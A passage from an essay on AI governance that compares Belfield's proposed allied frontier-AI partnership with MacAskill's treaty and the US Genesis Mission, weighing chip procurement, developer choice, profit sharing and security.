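An ally's threat to leave can be more powerful than a small vote. The Netherlands could vote against the American choice of developer under MacAskill's draft treaty and still lose, but under Belfield's plan it could threaten to withhold equipment that the project needed. That threat works only while the equipment is hard to replace, and a country that depends on American troops for its defence might not risk the dispute.

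The partnership would begin with a pilot in which the governments order the next generation of chips in advance, build one large computing cluster and train a frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would buy the following generation and train a larger model, repeating the decision every year or two. They could see how a developer handled security and safety before giving it more money, and could change the contractor between generations, so discovering a bad choice would cost much less than if they had committed to one company until AGI.

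Belfield would also deal with companies outside the project less directly than MacAskill would. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership, but other companies would not be banned from frontier training. Once the partnership had moved on to the next generation of chips, it could sell the older ones to licensed companies. Developers could join the partnership and share in the work, or stay outside and build smaller models or adapt the partnership's.

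The effect might still be close to a ban. A developer that always gets its chips a generation late will struggle to produce a frontier model, and after two or three rounds the partnership might have no credible replacement for its main contractor. The option to change developers between generations is therefore most valuable early, before preferential chip sales have weakened the other developers.

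#### Sharing the profits and the secrets

Companies in the partnership could profit from the models. Belfield thinks this is necessary because nationalising the companies would cost trillions of dollars and provoke long legal fights. Licensed companies and public agencies in each country could adapt the models and sell access to them, and the governments would get access for their own purposes. He leaves the exact division of profits to negotiation.

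Part of his case is that frontier AI will soon become too expensive for companies. He estimated that by 2030 a data centre for the largest training runs could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that later ones might cost more than any company could afford. These costs now look less certain to push developers into a partnership, because Anthropic's share listing suggests that a leading developer may be able to raise the money from investors without accepting a government's conditions.

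Belfield rates private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy. He puts the allied project first on five, second on security and last on feasibility. These ratings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to the debate. The allied project's high safety rating depends partly on the allies being able to question a reckless decision, which may be hard without votes or technical experts of their own.

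Security is the harder problem for his proposal, because every additional country brings more people who might leak the work. He mentions Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos. To reduce the risk, the partnership would keep its computers in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them and vet the staff. He points out that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies.

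This is a good answer to the fear that a foreign government would guard the model badly. It does less for the allies, who would rely on the United States both to protect the system and to let them use it. MacAskill's kill switches and foreign data centres address the worry about access, but they also add sites that someone could attack. It is hard to see how any joint project could fully resolve the concerns about both security and access.

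### The Genesis Mission

The US government has so far taken a looser approach. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which brings together the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia.

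The department didn't have to choose one company to build AGI, which is the hardest part of the proposals for a joint project. Its partners continued to develop and sell their own frontier models, and a laboratory that was disappointed with one model could try another. But the government had much less control than it would have in a joint project. It couldn't use these agreements to slow the whole field, and the ability to do that is one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting a single project.

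About ten weeks after the announcement, Trump banned Anthropic's technology across the government. The company's agreement with one department had not protected it from an argument with another. A programme with two dozen partners can probably survive the loss of one, even a very capable one. If Anthropic had been the only developer in a joint project, and its rivals had been barred from frontier training, the same ban could have stopped the work in every member country.

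The White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 didn't create a joint project either, because each company that signed it still decides what to build. American policy therefore remains closest to the version of Bostrom's model in which several companies compete, although foreign investors lack the firm guarantees against government interference that he thinks they would need.
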